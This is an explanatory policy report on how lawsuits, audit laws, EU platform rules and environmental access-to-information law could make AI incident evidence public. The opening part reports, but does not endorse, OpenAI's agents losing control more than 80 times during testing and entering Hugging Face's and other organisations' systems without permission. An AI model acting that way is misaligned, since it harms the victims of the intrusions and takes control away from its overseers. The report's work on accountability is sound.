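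California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it tested its models and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in an environment with exploitable flaws.

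The state wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for both defendants would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, but the orders and the evidence probably matter more than the penalties.

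According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound comparable. But IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a file it was not supposed to touch.

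OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the public cannot check it without descriptions of all the cases. OpenAI released descriptions of six when it published its framework for reporting misbehaviour in September.

OpenAI also says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It points to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published. It denies stonewalling the state and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

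In its complaint, the state gives a different account of the subpoena, saying OpenAI replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company had also not answered detailed questions from the attorney general.

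Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can give briefings without handing over documents. Seven weeks is also a short time to answer a large subpoena, and companies often hand over material in stages. But redacting the messages is harder to defend. If they include OpenAI's notices to victims such as Services Australia, the attorney general received less under subpoena than some victims already had.

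The complaint contains allegations rather than findings. It refers to attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information". If this means the Medicare portal, it contradicts the Australian government, which said that the portal held non-sensitive statistics. California's lawyers may have exaggerated or meant another database.

The complaint also helps to settle who discovered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's first public statement left unclear. According to the complaint, OpenAI now claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. A company has to be more careful with such statements in a legal dispute than in a blog post, because the other side will look for contradictions.

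### How a lawsuit can force out evidence

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before the trial, a process called discovery. If OpenAI refuses to hand something over, California can ask the judge to order it to, and the judge can punish OpenAI if it still refuses. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened".

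If California asks for the transcripts behind all of the 80 or so incidents, OpenAI may object that the request is too broad or that the transcripts contain trade secrets. The judge can narrow the request, but courts usually protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a document rather than withholding it from the other side entirely. They usually do this with a protective order, which lets the state's lawyers and experts read confidential material but forbids them to pass it on. The public and the victims still can't see the material at this stage.

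They may see more if the state relies on the transcripts in court, because California court records are generally open. A judge can seal a record only after finding that an overriding interest outweighs the public's right of access, that the sealing is no broader than necessary, and that nothing less restrictive would protect that interest. A judge would therefore rule on disputed passages, whereas the contracts between developers and evaluators don't provide for an outside ruling. The developer would also have to justify each cut instead of merely describing it.

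The rule does not apply to most documents that the parties exchange but never file as evidence. The public might eventually read a few dozen of the thousands of transcripts. California's lawyers would choose the ones that made OpenAI look bad, and OpenAI could then file others in its defence. This is a poor way to get a balanced picture of 80 incidents, but each side would have a strong incentive to point out what the other had left out. There was no opposing party to do this when OpenAI commented on drafts of METR and Redwood's report.

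A settlement could end the lawsuit before trial. It might include a public order requiring OpenAI to improve its monitoring, which would be useful, but leave the transcripts in the lawyers' files. Settling early often suits both sides, particularly when the evidence is embarrassing. The attorney general could make publication of the evidence a condition of settling, but the reported demands do not include that or a requirement to give victims their logs.

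Hugging Face is not a party to the case, so it has no automatic right to what California obtains. It could ask the judge to loosen the protective order, or bring its own lawsuit and request the same documents. Either option would be slow and expensive, and would mean opposing a company it has been working with. An organisation that does sue would benefit from California's work, since it would know which documents exist.

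Victims abroad can also seek evidence under a federal law known as Section 1782. It lets an American court order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for use in a foreign court case, including one that has not begun but is reasonably likely to. An Australian victim planning to sue at home could therefore ask a federal court in San Francisco for the agent's logs, even if the Australian police had not opened an investigation. The judge could refuse or attach conditions, and wanting to know what happened would not be enough without a serious case to bring in Australia.

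Lawsuits are useful only if the evidence still exists. Myrow reports that 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records on Hugging Face. SB 53 would not have ensured that these records were kept, because its five-year retention rule covers only the information that developers redact from published documents, not agents' transcripts.

Alabama had already issued its own subpoena in August. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include any unauthorised access by OpenAI's models to any device, network, account or database that month. This wording is sensible because a state that asked only about Hugging Face would learn nothing about victims OpenAI had not yet named.

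### The federal inquiry and the threat to state laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, is also conducting an industry-wide inquiry. Myrow says the inquiry followed the Hugging Face breach, though Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The FTC can order companies to produce documents and answer questions, and can ask a federal court to enforce the order, so it could compare several developers' internal records. California cannot do this in a case against OpenAI alone.

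However, the public might have to wait years for such an investigation to end, and what the FTC collects by compulsion is exempt from federal freedom-of-information requests. If the FTC accused a company of breaking the law, it would normally publish the accusation and any settlement, but not the files behind them. It could also close the inquiry without explaining what it had found.

The FTC can share confidential material with other American law enforcers, and with foreign ones that are investigating similar conduct and promise to protect the material. Australia's consumer regulator might therefore be able to obtain records that a parliamentary committee in Sydney could not. But the FTC decides whether to help, and the current administration has shown little support for foreign scrutiny of American AI companies.

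Federal action could also remove some of the access that states have created. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court can strike one down and Congress can override one with a federal statute.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement with CAISI counted as such a contract and required a developer to keep certain results secret, the developer might be excused from publishing them in California. The contract exception makes sense for military work, but the law does not limit it to that.

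The Office of Emergency Services may also let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's, as long as the federal rule is at least as strict, even if it doesn't require reports to California. Companies would then not have to report the same incident twice, but the state could stop receiving reports directly and have to ask a federal agency for them.

Some members of Congress have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to Reuters. This would extend something like the Illinois duty to the whole country. If the same bill overrode state laws, as many in the industry would like, people in California would lose SB 53's requirement to describe and justify redactions unless Congress included a similar one.

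## How well laws that require published audits have worked

Illinois's requirement for annual audits of frontier developers is too new to have a record. Two older laws, which weren't written for frontier developers, already require companies to publish audits. New York City has required them since July 2023 from employers that use automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them from the largest online platforms. The New York law has produced few audits, and most of those are hard to interpret. The DSA works better, partly because everyone knows which companies it covers.

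### Looking for audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 still complies with that law, though the employer may be breaking others.

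For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for the audits as job seekers would. About five months after the law took effect, they checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

Nobody outside the other 373 employers can tell whether they broke the law by not publishing audits. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could license the same tool, and only one would have to publish an audit because the other's recruiters gave the score slightly less weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and the law has no formal procedure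 for challenging that decision.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer may use no such tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit and kept it private to avoid trouble. Or it may have complied out of the students' sight, by sending notices by post or putting the audit on an obscure page. Because of this "null compliance", as they call it, a researcher cannot count the employers that failed to comply.

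Job seekers and researchers are therefore in the same position as the insurer in the earlier example, who didn't notice that the most dangerous developer had published nothing. Publishing is also risky for employers, because a low ratio may attract a discrimination claim and no federal rule protects them from one. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has good reason to decide that its recruiters don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues think employers' discretion may explain why 96% of the impact ratios in the audits they found were above 0.8.

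### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report among them. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. Some companies replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers finished checking their data against it, so they left it out.

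Many audits also left out a lot of applicants. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor excluded those people from the ratios. Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 50 women whose sex nobody recorded. The published impact ratio for women would still be 0.8. If the tool rejected all 50, it advanced 40 of 150 women, and their actual ratio was 0.53. If it advanced all 50, it advanced 90 of 150, and the ratio was 1.2.

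Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing people, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could in fact have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still enough to cast doubt on many of the reassuring results.

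An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, even if little or none of it is the employer's own. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same analyses. When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and in some cases auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, which probably tells applicants little or nothing useful.

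Most of these problems arose in audits that followed the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data or the software's inner workings. The city put the duty on employers because it has authority over them but not over vendors based elsewhere.

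### Enforcement by complaint

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Applicants cannot sue under the law, so they depend on the department to enforce it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

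The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these bias audits and produced all the ones in which Gerchick and colleagues found duplicated results.)

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that researchers knew had published audits, so the department's review could not have found a company that should have published an audit but hadn't.

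The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but there would be little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread, because applicants rarely know whether the law covers the tool that assessed them. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to train staff, record complaints properly and consult technical experts. It declined to research why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding unreported violations.

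The department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints, a fair point for a city agency with many other laws to enforce. Wright and colleagues had concluded that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Under the DSA, the European Commission decides which platforms and search engines are large enough for the strictest duties. The threshold is monthly use by 10% of the EU's population (Peers, 2026). The Commission publishes the list, so anyone can see which companies must publish an audit and whether one is missing.

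Each listed company must pay an independent firm to audit its compliance with the Act at least once a year, and must give that firm access to its data and premises. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and the auditor must explain why it could not examine any part it left out. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. It must publish the audit report and its own risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit.

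The company chooses its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. The Act limits this by banning fees that depend on the result and excluding firms that have recently sold the company other services related to the audit.

A company may remove confidential information from the public version, along with material that would expose its service to attack, undermine public security or harm users. It must send the full version to the Commission and a national regulator, with its reasons for the removals, so officials can compare the two versions. The Act does not require the company to publish those reasons. California's SB 53 does, but it does not require companies to send the full text to a regulator. A law for frontier audits could sensibly require companies to publish their reasons and to give a regulator the full text.

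However, the audits are slow. The first appeared in late 2024, more than a year after the duties began. A yearly report may be enough for a platform's complaints procedure, but an AI developer can release several models in a year.

### How a researcher gets platform data

The DSA also lets researchers obtain data themselves, so they can check a platform's claims without relying on its auditor. Article 40 of the Act offers two routes, as the European Commission (2025) explains. Researchers who meet certain conditions, including those at non-profit organisations, can get data that is already publicly accessible on the platform. For internal data, they must first go through vetting by a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. A team in Warsaw that wants internal data from a platform based in Ireland would go through these steps:

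1. The team applies through an online portal. It must show that it belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. It also has to disclose its funding, explain why it needs this data to study systemic risks in the EU, and promise to publish its results free of charge.
2. It can apply to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, or to the Polish one, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to Ireland.
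3. The Irish regulator makes the decision. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request that specifies the data and how the team will get access, for example in a secure computing environment.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request.
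5. The regulator has 15 days to decide on the changes. It can later end the team's access if the team no longer meets the conditions, as Mondaq notes.

Under this procedure, a platform can object that the data contains trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether the objection is justified. The platform must also propose an alternative, which makes it harder to use the objection to refuse outright. Evaluators' published contracts with AI developers have no equivalent.

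Article 40 does not mention a fee for access, so it neither expressly allows platforms to charge researchers nor expressly guarantees free access. Researchers still have to pay for their own staff and security.

The procedure is only for research. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*, the data must be used to study systemic risks or measures against them, and scholars still disagree about what counts as a systemic risk. A company such as Hugging Face that wanted to know what had happened to its own servers would probably fail at the first step because it has commercial interests. A foreign government would have to find a research team with a suitable project about risks in the EU.

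It is too early to say how well the procedure works. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using it to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. The Commission and national regulators have met platforms to help with the first requests.

### The fine on X

The Commission has already penalised a platform for obstructing the older and simpler route, which gives researchers access to public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. One of the three violations was that researchers could no longer collect public data from X independently and that X's own procedure for granting access was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital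 Services Act*. The other two concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine as lower than expected.

In its preliminary findings of July 2024, the Commission also objected that X's procedure could leave researchers no choice but to pay disproportionately high fees. A regulator can therefore treat a high price as a way of refusing access, even without a rule on charges.

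X had 90 working days to deal with the problems over researchers' access and advertisements. The European Commission accepted the company's action plan on 15 July 2026. It had opened its proceedings in December 2023, then took almost two years to impose a fine and another seven months to agree on a plan. That was too late for researchers who wanted to follow the European elections of June 2024 as they happened.

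The Commission provisionally reached a similar conclusion about researchers' access at Meta and TikTok in October 2025. As of 24 July 2026, its enforcement list showed no fine against either company.

### What the Act makes public about ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). It was the first generative AI service to come under the Act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, far above the threshold of about 45 million for this classification. The extra duties apply from January 2027.

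| Material | Who can get it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of advertisements shown in ChatGPT | Anyone | From January 2027 |
| Data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface | Researchers who meet the conditions | From January 2027 |
| Internal data relevant to systemic risks | Vetted researchers | From January 2027, once a regulator approves a request |
| OpenAI's risk assessment and the audit report | Anyone, with redactions | Probably spring 2028 |

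The last date assumes the timetable for the first platforms, which had a year to complete an audit and three months to publish it.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Commission classified the service because of its search function, but people often use ChatGPT without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If so, a vetted team could ask for OpenAI's internal data on how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis, and OpenAI could not simply refuse. Otherwise, researchers need OpenAI's consent to see such data.

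The Act is much less useful for the breaches of 2026, because even a complete audit of ChatGPT could leave out the internal models that were mostly responsible. The AI Act is the more relevant European law for those.

### Which lessons apply to frontier AI

Frontier AI laws should be able to avoid New York's problem with scope more easily, because only a few companies train frontier models and the laws use measurable thresholds such as computing power. But developers still make the first decision on individual documents and incidents. For example, they decide whether a new model is similarly safe to an earlier one and so needs no public summary in the EU, or whether an event is a critical safety incident in California. In either case, outsiders may see nothing and be unable to tell whether the developer has broken a rule.

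A company that decides a duty doesn't apply to it should therefore have to say so publicly and briefly explain why. New York could have required every large employer to state whether it used a covered tool, with a penalty for false statements. A developer could state that it had published no summary for a model because it considered the model similarly safe. That statement would reveal no trade secrets, and a researcher or rival could challenge the reason.

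Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies submit their audits to a regulator, which would keep every version in one public place. Keeping every version matters even more for AI models, which change faster than hiring tools. A bank that wants to know whether a developer has fixed a weakness needs to compare the old report with the new one. The regulator also needs staff who can understand the reports. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible problems where the city had found one, and a frontier audit is much harder to check than a table of selection rates.

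The secrecy rules need more changes. Selection rates can embarrass an employer, but they don't help anyone attack it, so there is little reason to withhold any of them. Platform data is more sensitive, mostly because it can reveal things about users, but removing names or keeping the data in a secure environment reduces that risk. The transcript of an AI agent's break-in may contain a working attack on somebody else's software, which remains dangerous even with all names removed. A secure environment would help too, but the grounds for objecting to access would have to cover danger to third parties as well as to the developer's own service.

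Results of frontier audits will also be harder to compare. The impact ratio is a single number whose legal definition rules out values above 1, yet 54% of the New York audits reported at least one such value because auditors chose different comparison groups. Frontier evaluations have no common measure, so a law that only required developers to publish their scores would probably produce scores that readers could not compare. The law would also have to require disclosure of the tested configuration, the number of attempts and what the auditor left out.

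Neither law was designed to give individuals their own records. A rejected applicant in New York may be able to read how women fared on average across several employers, but Local Law 144 does not entitle her to her own score. A hospital attacked by an AI agent would have a similar problem, because even a good published audit might not include the commands the agent ran on its network.

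## The right to environmental information and the glyphosate studies

While the laws on hiring tools and platforms make companies publish certain documents, environmental law lets anyone ask a public authority for documents it already holds, including studies that companies wanted to keep private. This right comes from the Aarhus Convention, a United Nations treaty that European governments signed in Aarhus, Denmark, in June 1998. Most European countries and the EU belong to it, but the United States does not. In 2019 a toxicologist and four members of the European Parliament used this right to win access to unpublished industry studies of the weedkiller glyphosate. Like the findings of many AI audits, those studies contained a company's private safety data on a product whose risks fell on other people.

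### How a request works

Article 4 of the *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (UK Treaty Series, 2005) allows anyone to ask a public authority for environmental information, including copies of documents, without stating an interest in it. Environmental information covers the state of air, water and soil, the substances and activities that affect them, and the resulting effects on human health. Public authorities include governments at every level and some private bodies with public duties.

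Article 3(9) rules out discrimination by citizenship, nationality or residence, so a farmer in Kenya who asks a German authority about a pesticide has the same right as a farmer in Bavaria. The UN's 1986 rule on satellite data, by contrast, gives rights only to states.

The authority must answer as soon as possible and within a month, or two months if the material is large and complex. It must give reasons for a refusal, in writing if the request was in writing, and explain how to challenge it. If an authority ignores, wrongly refuses or inadequately answers a request, Article 9 entitles the applicant to go to a court or another independent body. A country that relies on its courts for this must also offer a quicker review that is free or inexpensive. Members of the public can also ask the treaty's Compliance Committee to examine a country's conduct. The foreword to UNECE's *Aarhus Convention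 Implementation Guide* calls the committee "a unique body inspired by human rights treaty mechanisms". Its findings do not bind governments as a court's would.

An authority may refuse a request that is manifestly unreasonable, too general or for unfinished material. It may also refuse if disclosure would harm interests such as public security, a criminal inquiry, personal privacy, intellectual property or commercial confidentiality. It must interpret these exceptions narrowly, consider the public interest in disclosure, and release any parts of a document it can separate from the confidential ones.

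Under the treaty, an authority cannot rely on commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. The EU regulation that applies the treaty to EU bodies presumes that the public interest in disclosing information that "relates to emissions into the environment" outweighs commercial interests, so those bodies do not weigh the two. The presumption does not override the exception for public security. The hospital in Lyon, in the earlier example, could not rely on this presumption and would have to persuade the European Commission that the public interest in a model report outweighed the developer's commercial interests.

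### Who asked for the glyphosate studies

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the EU has to prove that its active substance is safe, and again when the approval comes up for renewal. In the renewal for glyphosate, Germany drafted the assessment and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU agency, organised the review.

In April 2014 Anthony Tweedale, whom EUbusiness describes as a toxicologist, asked EFSA for two studies that the public could not read. They had been used to set the acceptable daily intake of glyphosate, the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. The EU General Court's *Tweedale v EFSA* (2019) explains how. Laboratories had given pregnant rabbits high doses of glyphosate and looked for harm to the mothers and foetuses. The regulators took 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day as the dose with no observed harm and divided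 it by a safety factor of 100. This gave a limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, up from 0.3. For someone weighing 70 kilograms, the acceptable amount rose from 21 to 35 milligrams a day.

EFSA refused, saying the studies would reveal their owners' know-how and commercial strategy. It thought the published version of the German assessment fully met the public's interest in the science. Tweedale had complained that the public summaries were missing or gave no details of the studies' protocols or results.

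The second request followed a public disagreement between two expert bodies. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November EFSA published its conclusion that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. EFSA said the conclusions differed partly because it had considered studies the cancer agency had not assessed. Some of those studies were unpublished, so the cancer agency could not have examined them.

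Four Green members of the European Parliament, Heidi Hautala, Benedek Jávor, Michèle Rivasi and Bart Staes, asked EFSA for the evidence on glyphosate in March 2016. Their request first covered about 1,500 studies, and 75 unpublished studies remained after they narrowed it, according to the EU General Court's *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019). In December 2016 EFSA gave them the raw data and the results in tables and figures but withheld the methods and discussion sections. They sued over the 12 studies they considered most important.

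EFSA argued that releasing the raw data was enough for outside scrutiny, and that the companies had invested heavily in the studies. But raw data without the methods can be nearly as hard to check as a conclusion without the data. A reader could count the tumours in each group of mice without knowing exactly how the laboratory had run the experiment, or why its scientists thought a particular tumour was unrelated to glyphosate. AI developers, by contrast, usually publish their conclusions and withhold the primary data.

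### Why EFSA lost

The General Court overturned both refusals on 7 March 2019. The deciding question in both cases was whether a laboratory study of rats, mice or rabbits "relates to emissions into the environment".

EFSA argued that the studies did not concern actual emissions. The court replied that farmers spray glyphosate on fields, that it had been approved in the EU since 2002, and that residues were present in plants, water and food.

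EFSA also argued that a link with emissions was not enough, and the court agreed in principle. In 2016 the EU's highest court had ruled that information directly linked to emissions does not automatically qualify as information on emissions, because otherwise business secrets would have very little protection. But under the same ruling, the category does include data on the effects of emissions and information that lets the public check whether an authority assessed emissions correctly. The glyphosate studies qualified because the approval depended on them.

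Finally, EFSA argued that the animals had received far higher doses than people ever would. The court answered that a study's purpose matters more than its laboratory conditions. If the studies had nothing to do with real exposure, EFSA could not sensibly have used them to decide that real exposure was safe.

This answer is persuasive, but the court had some trouble reconciling it with the 2016 rulings, which excluded tests of doses well above those used in practice. It did so by treating the animal studies as tests of "the most unfavourable realistic conditions", but that description doesn't fit feeding rabbits large doses through a tube very well. EFSA's reliance on the studies is a better reason to disclose them.

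Once the presumption applied, the companies' commercial interests could not justify withholding the studies, even if the applicants already had enough material to check EFSA's work. EFSA said the ruling "provides orientation" for bodies that handle such requests, according to FeedNavigator's *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies* (2019).

| | Tweedale | The four MEPs |
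|---|---|---|
| Request | April 2014 | March 2016 |
| EFSA releases raw data | Decides to in October 2017, three years into the lawsuit | December 2016 |
| EU renews glyphosate's approval | December 2017 | December 2017 |
| Court overturns the refusal | March 2019 | March 2019 |

The applicants won 15 months too late to use the full studies in the debate over the renewal. The EU has since approved glyphosate for another ten years. Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe, a campaign group, and five of its members are challenging that decision in court, and the manufacturer Bayer has joined the case on the Commission's side (PAN Europe's *Bayer joins EU Commission to defend glyphosate in EU Court*). The campaigners' evidence includes scientists' warnings to the EU authorities, found in letters they obtained through an access request (PAN Europe's *Next step*). Documents that arrive too late for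 one decision can therefore still be useful in a dispute about the next.

Getting documents has not become much faster since 2019. In December 2020 the environmental group ClientEarth asked the Commission for documents on the approval of two other pesticides, and the Commission refused in July 2021. The General Court ruled for ClientEarth in March 2026, as Eccles and Brzeziński (2026) report in *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access*. Companies can also sue to block disclosure, as the manufacturer Arysta Lifescience did when EFSA decided to disclose the full list of ingredients mixed with the active substance in one pesticide (EU General Court, 2025).

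### What the 2019 reform changed

Three months after the glyphosate judgments, the EU changed its food law so that people would no longer have to request most of these studies. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) mentions a citizens' initiative against glyphosate, which had drawn attention to the secrecy of industry studies. Since March 2021, EFSA has had to publish the studies supporting an application once it finds the application valid. Outsiders can read them while EFSA is assessing the application, and EFSA must ask the public whether other relevant evidence exists.

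A company can ask EFSA to keep parts of a study confidential. It must submit a full copy and a redacted one, mark each redaction and explain how disclosure would cause significant harm. EFSA publishes the redacted copy straight away and decides within ten weeks whether to accept the redactions. If EFSA rejects a request, the company can ask it to reconsider and then go to court.

The general list of what a company may keep secret is short:

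- its production methods
- its commercial links with other producers or importers
- its suppliers, market shares and business strategy
- the exact composition of the product

Production methods and composition lose this protection when they are relevant to assessing safety. Laws on particular products can add to the list, but EFSA must always publish its conclusions about foreseeable effects on health. AI developers' agreements with evaluators use much looser terms, such as "commercially sensitive".

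The reform also makes it harder for companies to withhold unfavourable studies. Companies must register each study they commission to support an application, and laboratories in the EU must register it separately. If a company leaves a registered study out of its application without a good reason, EFSA rejects the application, which delays the company by at least six months. Under similar rules, the Californian developer in the earlier example, which described only the 35 reassuring tests out of 40, would have had to register all 40.

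However, EFSA publishes the register entries only after a company applies. If a company abandons a product because of alarming results, the public may never hear of them. That is tolerable for a pesticide nobody will spray, but it would be a serious gap for AI, because a model used only internally can still do harm.

Studies can be published without letting competitors benefit from a company's investment for free. Readers must agree to respect intellectual property and the rules that stop a rival from using the studies in its own application. This largely answers EFSA's earlier argument about investment, since a pesticide company mainly needs to protect its exclusive use of a study, which it can keep even if everyone has read it.

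When there is serious controversy, the Commission can also ask EFSA to commission new studies at the EU's expense to verify the existing evidence. The public then doesn't have to rely only on tests that the manufacturer designed and paid for.

### What a reasonable charge includes

Article 4(8) of the Aarhus Convention lets authorities charge for supplying information, but only "a reasonable amount", and they must publish a schedule of charges in advance. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted this limit in a dispute over a £17 charge.

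A property search company, PSG Eastbourne, had asked East Sussex County Council in England for environmental information to pass on to people involved in a property deal. The council charged it £1 to £4.50 per item. The charges covered the information team's whole cost, including the time it spent maintaining a database that other departments also used. The company complained, and an English tribunal referred the question to the court.

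In *East Sussex County Council v Information Commissioner* (2015), the CJEU held that a charge for supplying environmental information may include only the costs of supplying it, and that the total must be reasonable. The court also held that an authority cannot pass on the cost of keeping the information available, because people may inspect it on the authority's premises for free.

| Cost | Can the authority charge for it? |
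|---|---|
| Postage and photocopying | Yes |
| Staff time spent finding the information and putting it in the required form | Yes |
| Overheads for that staff time | Yes |
| Maintaining the database, including overheads | No |
| Letting people consult public registers or inspect the information on site | No |

For example, suppose an information team costs £100,000 a year, including overheads, and answers 5,000 requests. To recover all of that, it would have to charge an average of £20 per request. But if it spends 70% of its time on the database, only £30,000 of its costs come from answering requests, so it can charge an average of £6.

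Even a charge limited to these costs can be too high. The court ruled that it must not exceed what the applicant can afford or appear objectively unreasonable, given the public interest in protecting the environment. The applicant's wealth alone does not justify a high charge. The court thought that East Sussex's charges would probably be reasonable once the council had removed the database costs. In a later case, the British information regulator, the ICO, found another council's charge of £325 unreasonable. The ICO's *Counting the cost of accessing environmental information* reports this decision and advises authorities not to charge routinely.

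Under the same rule, a hospital that asked for an AI agent's logs could be charged for the time spent finding and copying them, but not for the audit or for storing the logs. Redaction would be harder to classify because the judgment does not mention it, though it might count as putting information "in the form required". Removing other people's secrets from transcripts millions of tokens long could take far more work than finding the transcripts, so the limit on the total charge would matter more than it did in East Sussex.

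### How far the comparison with AI audits holds

EFSA's arguments resemble the ones for keeping AI findings private. It argued that the owners of the studies had invested in them, that the studies contained know-how, and that an expert body had already checked them. The argument about laboratory doses could also be adapted to AI. A developer that tests a model with its safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach, could object that customers never use the model that way. Under the General Court's reasoning, that would be a weak reason for secrecy if the developer or a regulator had relied on the test to decide that the model was safe enough to release.

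But the Aarhus Convention would not have helped Hugging Face, even if it had covered AI, because it applies only to information held by or for public authorities. Pesticide companies have to give their studies to a regulator before they can sell anything, whereas OpenAI kept its agents' transcripts on its own systems. METR is not a public authority either. A similar right for AI would cover the model reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office, but it would cover the logs of a breach only if a regulator had collected them.

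Government testing institutes are public authorities, but another exception could protect much of what they hold. An authority may refuse to release information from a third party that had no legal duty to supply it, could not have been put under one, and does not consent to its release. Developers give models and data to Britain's AISI voluntarily, so they could probably rely on an exception like this. The exception is sensible, because developers might otherwise stop cooperating. It also means that a law giving AISI the power to demand information would make that information easier for the public to obtain.

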